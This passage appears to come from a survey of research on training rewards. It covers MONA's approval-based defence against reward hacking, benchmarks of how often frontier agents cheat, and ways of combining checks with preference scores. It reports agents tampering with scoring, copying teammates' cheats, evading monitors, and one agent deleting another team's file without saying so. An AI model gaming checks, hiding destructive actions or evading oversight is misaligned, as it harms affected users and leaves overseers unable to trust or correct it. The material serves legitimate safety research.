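They also tested intermediate versions that counted rewards only a limited number of steps ahead, called the horizon. A longer horizon made hacking more likely, but it also helped the agent finish the task when the approval was inaccurate. Even with very noisy approval, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. The researchers could find it easily because they knew what the hack looked like, but a developer who cannot recognize the hack would have more trouble.

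### When approval depends on results

A developer might try to improve the overseer's forecasts by basing them on results. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model, one that was no longer learning, finish the task after the agent's action. They then used the final score as approval. Reward hacking came back because the agent learned to influence what the frozen model did next. In the prime number example, easy tests would earn high approval if a frozen model passed them.

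Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to determine approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Source of approval | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Plans that the overseer can follow but perhaps not carry out |
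| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | More complicated plans, and hacks that the forecasters foresee but don't report as hacks |
| The overseer finishes the task, and the result determines approval | Ways to steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Most hacks that work in the simulation |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | The same hacks as under ordinary reinforcement learning |

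They expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, because judging a plan is usually easier than producing it.

The table also clarifies the disagreement over feedback after the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues note that Liang and colleagues' method addresses sycophancy, which takes only a single step. MONA does not solve sycophancy, because a flattering answer can win immediate approval and an agent still gains by making a bad action look good to the overseer. Feedback after the outcome makes a bad action harder to disguise, but it can also reward a multi-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want to combine MONA with methods that help overseers judge each step.

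They also advise against using MONA on current systems. A MONA agent could hardly learn a move like AlphaGo's, because no overseer would have approved it in advance, and in 2025 they judged that current systems could do too little harm to justify this limitation. For now, they recommend monitoring agents more closely and correcting the hacks that turn up, except where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable. Training an agent with ordinary reinforcement learning to satisfy an imperfect monitor may teach it to evade the monitor.

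### Replacing the perfect overseer

The overseer in the grid world was perfect because its approval came from the correct solution. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when the overseer has to learn from examples.

Heath first confirmed the original contrast using DeepMind's released result files. Heath then trained two classifiers, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and one to predict whether it would lead to hacking. The difference between their predictions served as approval.

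| Training | Hacked the reward | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

In the last row, the agent neither hacked nor did its task about 88% of the time. It might have avoided hacking only because it couldn't carry out a plan. It was also trained in a single run of 1,536 steps, compared with about a million steps in the original experiments. With more training, it might have learned the task or learned to exploit the classifiers' mistakes. Heath's result therefore leaves open whether MONA works with an imperfect overseer, but it does show that a low hacking rate means little unless the agent can do the task.

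### How often current agents cheat

The case for accepting MONA's drawbacks depends partly on how well other methods control reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

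The table gives results for eight of the 20 models. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
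| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so frequent cheating is not inevitable in current agents. But these rates are averages, so a rate of 4% could mean that a model cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24. The tracker also can't show which training methods produced the low rates.

How often agents cheat also depends on their circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. On a new problem,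 agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record.

These agents picked up the behaviour from one another while working, so changing the reward in training might not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues similarly say that MONA removes a training incentive to hack but cannot guarantee that an agent has no other reason to do so.

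Training on flawed checks can also affect a model's behaviour outside the training tasks. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic describes training a large model on many of its own production tasks that were open to reward hacking. The model learned to hack, and InternetUA reports that such cheating led to more serious misbehaviour elsewhere. Anthropic considers it plausible that its normal training could have produced a similar model without its efforts to prevent and detect hacking, and acknowledges that the industry has no general solution.

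### When each premise holds

Suppose training on results produces a strategy that scores better than any plan an overseer would approve, and nobody understands why. With probability p it really is better, by an amount G. Otherwise it is a hack that does harm L. Allowing such strategies is worthwhile on average if pG > (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (G + L)

p has to exceed 0.5 if a hack would do as much harm as a good strategy would do good, and 0.99 if the hack would do 99 times as much harm.

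Silver and Sutton's premise holds best in games and formal mathematics. A winning position in Go is what the player wants, and a checked proof of the right statement is a real proof, so p is close to 1 however strange the strategy looks. L is also small, because a bad move in a practice game harms nobody. Materials research can come close if the measured strength is what engineers need and they test each new material before using it.

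The premise is weaker for an agent whose reward is profit. Farquhar and colleagues imagine one that discovers it can make money by emailing ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. This strategy is a crime, even though the profit is real. Training the agent harder also makes it better at finding such opportunities, so evidence that the reward was safe for a weaker agent may not apply to a stronger one.

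MONA assumes that an overseer can forecast which steps will help, that the overseer is hard to fool, and that no single step can do unacceptable harm. These assumptions are plausible for a routine code change, where an experienced maintainer can assess the plan before anyone writes the code. They are much less plausible for drug discovery, where experts often cannot predict which compound will work. Rewarding their forecasts would steer the agent towards their mistakes.

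Kahneman and Klein's condition also applies to MONA's overseers, who need prompt, clear feedback on results to improve their forecasts. But if that feedback comes from a flawed score, they may learn to approve the first step of a hack.

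## Training rewards that combine human preference with checked outcomes

MONA adds an overseer's approval to an immediate reward, and many other training methods also combine human judgment with a checked result. A developer may have a program that recognizes correct answers and a preference score for everything else people want, such as clarity or a suitable tone. Fixed blends of two such signals improved sales forecasts, but neither signal was under optimization pressure in that setting. In training, how the developer combines the signals determines what a model can gain by neglecting one of them.

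Developers have four main options:

- A weighted sum adds the two scores, so a high preference score can make up for a failed check.
- A gate lets preference rank answers only within the correct group or within the incorrect group.
- A schedule trains on the check first and adds preference late.
- A limit uses preference to set an acceptable range, and gives no extra reward for exceeding it.

### When a polished wrong answer wins

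Let V be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let P be a preference score between 0 and 1, and let w be the share of the weight on preference. The weighted sum is

(1 − w)V + wP

Suppose a reward gives weight w to a human preference score and 1 − w to a correctness check, which scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct but blunt answer with a preference score of 0.4 gets a reward of 1 − w + 0.4w = 1 − 0.6w. A wrong but polished answer with a preference score of 0.95 gets 0.95w. The two rewards are equal when 1.55w = 1, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward when w is above about 0.645.

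In general, the wrong answer wins when w is above 1/(1 + g), where g is its lead in preference. The lead cannot exceed 1 on this scale, so any weight below 0.5 is safe. But many reward models give scores with no upper bound. If the wrong answer leads by 5 points, the threshold falls to 1/6, or about 0.17, and it falls further if training produces wrong answers with larger leads.

The table compares the sum, a gate and a limit for four answers to the same prompt. The gate keeps rewards for wrong answers between −0.05 and 0.05 and rewards for correct ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The limit gives full reward to any correct answer with a preference score of at least 0.3.

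| Answer | Sum, 70% of weight on preference | Gate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, preference 0.8 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Correct, preference 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Wrong, preference 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Wrong, preference 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0 |

The weight in a sum can also have less effect than it seems to. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a common training method called GRPO. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in the group is correct, V is the same for all of them, so subtracting the average removes it. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes w as well. In a group of two correct answers with preference scores of 0.4 and 0.8, the rewards become −1 and +1 whether preference has 1% of the weight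 or 90%. So the weight matters only for prompts where some answers pass the check and others fail, and preference alone decides what the model learns from the rest.

### HERO's gate

The gate in the table comes from HERO, a method for training models on mathematics problems (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, *Hybrid Reinforcement*, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026). HERO first divides the answers to a prompt into those the checker accepts and those it rejects. Within each group, it rescales the reward model's scores to span the range assigned to that group. It also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

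They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 2,000 problems at a time. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average percentage correct on four tests whose answers are easy to check, and the second is the average on two tests whose answers are hard to check. Before this training, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
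| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

Tao and colleagues also tried weighted sums, with 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight on the checker. These scored between 55.9 and 58.7 on the easily checked tests, and between 60.2 and 61.4 on one of the harder tests. The checker alone scored 58.3 and 61.0, so adding the reward model this way brought almost no improvement. HERO scored 62.0 and 73.2. Without the extra weight for some prompts, it still scored 60.8 and 69.4, which suggests that the gate accounts for most of the gain. But the harder test has only 250 questions, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

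Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones. This makes sense for difficult problems, where the checker may reject all of a model's attempts and so give it nothing to learn from. In those cases, the training signal comes only from the reward model, and the checker can't correct it if it scores the wrong kind of mistake higher.

This experiment used no human preferences. The reward model had learned from math answers that a program could check, so it and the checker both estimated correctness. So HERO's results are good evidence for using a gate to combine a strict and a lenient estimate of one goal, but they don't show what happens when people want something other than correctness, such as a friendlier explanation.

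### What a gate costs when the checker is wrong

A gate treats a correct answer that the checker wrongly rejects the same way as a polished wrong answer. In the first example, suppose the answer with a preference score of 0.95 was correct but gave a time as "180 minutes" when the checker accepted only "3 hours". A sum with 70% of the weight on preference would rank it above the blunt answer, but the gate gives it 0.05, far below every accepted answer.

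Such errors can be frequent. Tao and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on 750 answers to problems chosen because they were hard to check. The checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they accepted only 10%, 39% and 68% of the correct ones. If half of a model's 16 answers were correct, the best checker would accept about five of those eight, and about a quarter of the answers it rejected would be correct. With the weakest checker, almost half of the rejected answers would be correct.

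The reward model made the opposite error. With a low cutoff, it accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. HERO can use its scores to rank a correct answer that the checker wrongly rejected above the other rejected answers, which helps when the checker rejects every answer in a group. But if the checker accepts some of them, training still pushes the model away from the wrongly rejected one.

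The results from training on hard-to-check problems show this drawback. Training with the checker alone left the model slightly worse on the easily checked tests than before training. Training with HERO improved the model a lot, but beat training with the reward model alone by only 1.7 points on those tests, compared with 5.6 points when the training problems were easy to check.

Dropping the checker would not be safe either. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with only the reward model, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. But accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then almost to zero.

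### VARL's comparison with human examples

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a stricter gate called VARL. They multiply the check by a second score:

reward = V × D

D is the probability that a person wrote the answer, as estimated by a second model called the discriminator. A wrong answer always gets zero reward, and a correct one gets more if it looks like human work. The discriminator learns from human examples and the model's own correct answers, and it keeps learning as the model changes.

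This retraining makes D harder to exploit than a fixed reward model. If a kind of answer makes up a share h of the human examples and m of the model's answers, an ideal discriminator gives it D = h/(h + m). Suppose people rewrite a whole program in 5% of their bug fixes, and the model does so in 50%. A rewrite then scores 0.05/0.55 ≈ 0.09, and a small edit scores 0.95/1.45 ≈ 0.66. Once the model also rewrites programs only 5% of the time, both kinds of fix score 0.5, so the reward no longer favours small edits. A reward model that merely favoured small edits would keep pushing the model towards ever smaller ones.

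In the bug-fixing experiment, VARL raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 65%. Training on the tests alone reached similar accuracy, but that model tended to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions not to. Training on the discriminator alone produced small edits without improving accuracy, so the discriminator had learned what human fixes look like but not how to tell whether a fix works.

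Story writing had no real check, so another language model compared each story with a human-written one, and its choice replaced V. VARL's stories won 22% of these comparisons, up from 2%, and were more varied than stories from a model trained only to win. The discriminator was also a model, though people had written the example stories.

VARL can also help when a checker is too lenient. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed check, it raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, while a model given ordinary training learned to exploit the flaw. Under VARL, a solution that cheats passes the check but earns little reward because it does not resemble the human examples. HERO's narrower range would penalize such a solution much less, because every accepted answer earns at least 0.95. Neither gate helps when the checker rejects a good answer.

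Because D has a wide range, VARL can give a less accurate model a higher average reward, even though it never scores a wrong answer above a correct one. A model that passes 80% of the time with an average D of 0.3 averages 0.24, while one that passes 60% of the time with an average D of 0.5 averages 0.30. With HERO's ranges, a model that passes 60% of the time can average at most 0.65, and one that passes 80% averages at least 0.75. VARL's accuracy did not suffer in the bug-fixing experiment, but a developer would need to check this for other tasks.

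VARL's human signal comes from what people wrote, not from choices between two answers. That works well where human habits are worth copying, as with small bug fixes that a colleague can review quickly. But if people usually skip documentation, the discriminator will score documented code lower.

### DeepSeek-R1's late preference rewards

DeepSeek trained R1 with checked outcomes for most of the process and used no reward models for mathematics, coding and logic problems. The last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added preference rewards and general prompts only for the final 400 because, according to the paper, more steps with preference rewards may lead to reward hacking. In one of DeepSeek's runs, the reward from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell.

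Most of these preferences came from an earlier DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, and made sure that winning and losing answers were about equally long across the dataset. It trained a separate safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines.

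The table compares R1 before and after the whole last stage.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preference) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| C-SimpleQA (facts, in Chinese) | 66.9 | 63.7 |

The preference scores rose steeply without any loss in mathematics or coding, as DeepSeek intended with the schedule. But the paper does not compare this run with one that used preference rewards throughout, and the same stage included more training on checked problems. A language model judged both preference benchmarks and may share biases with the model that labelled the training pairs.

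A schedule works like early stopping for one of the signals. It stops training on that signal while more reward still means better answers, before the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found. When the decline begins depends on the reward model, so 400 steps may be too many or too few for another developer. DeepSeek's schedule also avoids the problem of the polished wrong answer, because each prompt has either a check or a preference score, never both, although both signals change the same model.

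DeepSeek let a human preference override performance in one respect. R1 tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. In a trial on a smaller model, this slightly lowered coding scores and left mathematics scores about the same. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find reasoning in one language easier to read. The developers used their own judgment to choose what to reward, then scored every answer with a simple count of words in that language.

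### A limit on reasoning length

A limit suits properties that people want within a certain range, such as length. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempts to control how much a model reasons before it answers. The model, from Gnani.AI, works in English and eight Indian languages. The company made these attempts in an experimental branch that it did not release.

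A second model, the judge, compared the final answers without access to the reasoning, so its verdicts did not control reasoning length. The researchers first added a bonus for the shortest reasoning. The average reasoning length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores improved. They then rewarded closeness to a target length, but this still shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the score on a mathematics competition by more than 25 points. The version they kept penalizes only reasoning beyond a generous budget, so cutting reasoning from 4,000 characters to 400 earns no extra reward if both lengths are within the budget.

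A limit requires less information from people than a preference score, because they only have to say what is unacceptable. It also gives the model less to exploit. But a barely acceptable answer and an excellent one both satisfy it, so it is a poor choice for improving a story or an explanation that already meets the minimum.

### A 70:30 mixture that became 80:20

The experiments on the Indic model also show how a developer can lose control of the proportions. The released version learned only from tasks that a program could check. It improved at mathematics and science, but the checks did not require it to answer in the language of the question. On a test of finding answers in Indian-language texts, the share of its answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

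For open-ended tasks, Raj and colleagues trained the judge on 98,327 comparisons in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, all made by Google's Gemini Flash. They never checked the judge against the preferences of people who speak these languages. Training the experimental branch on the judge's verdicts raised a coding score by 13.2 points and a general knowledge score by 8.8. But scores on the text-search tasks fell by 24 to 38 points, mainly because the model now put short answers inside friendly sentences.

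To bring back some discipline, Raj and colleagues gave 70% of prompts to the judge and 30% to automatic checks. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. When all 16 pass or all 16 fail, comparing them teaches the model nothing, so the training program discards the group. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of this is

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

For a problem that the model solves half the time, the chance is about 1 in 33,000. It rises to 44% if the model solves the problem 95% of the time, and to 85% if it solves it 99% of the time. The program discarded 35% to 49% of the automatically checked groups, because the model nearly always solved or nearly always missed many of the problems. It discarded none of the judge's groups, because the judge always had to rank one answer above another. If 40% of the checked groups are discarded, a 70:30 mixture of judged to checked groups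 becomes 70:18, or about 80:20.

The program also had to generate replacements, which made each step take 2.27 times as long, and the researchers stopped the run after 30 steps. They describe the mixture as a failure, but the run shows only that this set of problems could not produce the intended mixture. No one tested whether a true 70:30 mixture would have restored the lost skills. Choosing problems that the model solves sometimes but not always would have kept far more of the checked groups. Raj and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate its own earlier version, which recovered 81% of the losses.

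### Turning written feedback into yes-or-no questions

Models supplied most of the preferences in these experiments, whereas *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a method developed at NVIDIA, starts with written feedback from more than 7,000 people on AI answers. A reviewer might say that some code solves the problem but has no comments. A language model turns this into separate principles, each marked yes or no, such as "correctness: yes" and "includes comments: no". The reward model then learns to predict whether an answer satisfies a given principle.

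During the conversion, the language model has to quote the passage that supports each principle, and a program rejects quotations that don't match the feedback. Wang and colleagues also drop principles that an answer only partly satisfies, because people disagree about what "partly" means. Finally, they keep a principle only if every other reviewer of the same answer mentioned something similar. These filters leave about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles.

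Three volunteers checked 126 examples, and their majority verdict matched the extracted principle 89% of the time. The volunteers agreed only moderately with one another, so deciding what a reviewer meant takes some judgment.

The last filter removes much of the noise, but it also removes observations that only one person made. If one reviewer notices a security hole and the other two write about clarity, the filter drops the security hole from the data. Experts often contribute this kind of observation, so the filter is a poor way to collect rare expertise, though it is reasonable for learning what people commonly value.

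When trained on the same amount of data, the resulting reward models outperformed ordinary Bradley–Terry models. The best scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a reward model picks the better answer. Both tests mostly measure correctness, so Wang and colleagues built a third for qualities such as clarity and repetition. They also used the method to train Qwen3-32B, which then matched or exceeded o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on three general benchmarks.

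RLBFF expresses human opinions as checks instead of weighing the two against each other. This lets a developer see why an answer scored badly and choose which principles to reward. The developer still has to decide how much each principle counts.

### Adding up a rubric

A rubric raises the same question. It is a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt, like the lists that maintainers write for FrontierCode. A language model checks an answer against the list, and the developer turns the results into a reward. The usual formula divides the weights of the satisfied criteria by the total:

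reward = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if not. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version that also rewards an answer for avoiding listed faults. The alternative is to show a judge the whole list and ask for one overall score.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The right formula and a safe dose are worth 5 points each, the reason for giving only part of the calculated amount is worth 4, and three other items are worth 3, 3 and 2. Leaving aside a small penalty item, an answer that meets every criterion except the safe dose gets 17 of 22 points, or 77%. An answer that gives only the safe dose and the reason for it gets 9 points, or 41%, though a doctor would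 probably prefer it to the first.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions, using either a single overall score or a fixed sum of scores as the reward. A model was the judge in both cases. The single overall score gave the best results, and they describe fixed sums as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

Giving the judge written criteria improved training a great deal. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations scored against physicians' criteria, training on a judge's overall rating reached 23.9% without a rubric. With a rubric, it reached 34.8% when people wrote the criteria and 35.9% when a model wrote them from good reference answers, but only 32.0% when the model had no reference answers. The interviewers of recruits in Israel had similar success with an overall rating after they had scored each trait.

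### More points and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates the effect of adding up the scores by training Qwen3-4B on medical criteria and varying how the reward combines them. The weighted sum, the grouped criteria and the overall score all use the same criteria word for word, while the last reward in the table rewrites each group as a single description. The paper measures coverage, which is the score on detailed criteria like those in training, and appropriateness, which is the score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the important decision right for this user, for example by clearly stating that the person needs emergency care.

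| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The weighted sum improved coverage but more than halved appropriateness. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with over 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. In another answer, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after 2,165 characters.

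A test on the untrained model's answers shows why. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore gain about 6 points by replacing its most important advice with the name of another relevant item. Length was not the main cause, because answers 42% shorter did barely better.

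Grouped criteria earn points only when the response meets all of them. Suppose the urgent referral and a reminder to drink water carry equal weight, and the model gets the referral right 20% of the time. If the reward sums the two scores, always including the reminder earns half of their combined weight. If the reward requires both, the reminder earns only a fifth on average, because it counts only when the referral is right. FrontierCode's blocking criteria follow the same principle. The last row of the table adds conditions that cancel all of a group's points, such as delaying urgent care.

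None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to its level before training. The untrained model gave cautious answers that missed many of the detailed criteria, so some of the difference is a trade-off. But even the best rewards give higher scores for additional material. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found a similar reversal, in which judges with a rubric preferred the trained model and judges without one preferred the original. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, that paper attributed the reversal to rubrics that leave out important faults. Both explanations may be right, since no way of adding up the criteria can penalize a fault the rubric omits.

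The pattern also varies by subject. An overall score beat the weighted sum in dialogue too. In science, however, the overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups. In writing, the weighted sum improved appropriateness by 16 points.

### Formulas and overall scores

In these trials, an overall score did better than a weighted sum in medicine and dialogue, whereas the older research found that formulas combine evidence better than people do in their heads. But the trials differ from the older studies in two important ways.

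The overall score came from a language model, which received the same instructions for every answer. The psychologists who rated candidates for management jobs did worse than consistent random weights because they combined the evidence differently from one candidate to the next. A model can vary too, but it doesn't get tired or bored, and a developer can keep its settings constant. The trials therefore compare two nearly mechanical procedures and provide little evidence about how a person's overall verdict would perform.

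The other difference is optimization pressure. A sum of reasonable criteria may rank ordinary answers well, just as equal weights ranked students well. But the model in the medical trial changed its answers to collect the easiest points. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

The exact weights do seem to matter little, consistent with one part of the older finding. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the labels for each criterion's importance did no harm (38.8% without them and 37.2% with them), and other weights did not help in the medical trial. But equal weights can still give criteria unequal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad answers more sharply on some criteria than on others. If it gives 0.9 or 0.1 on one criterion and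 0.6 or 0.4 on another, meeting the first raises an equally weighted reward four times as much as meeting the second.

The medical results are stronger evidence against adding up independent criteria than against formulas in general. Training with a formula that required groups of the same criteria to be met together scored 34.9 for appropriateness, and training with an overall score reached 36.7, a gap well within the variation between training runs. A developer who knows which criteria are indispensable can write that into a formula, so an overall score is more useful when nobody can say in advance which omission would ruin an answer. Physicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness, but a model applied them, and physicians did not give the overall scores in either trial.
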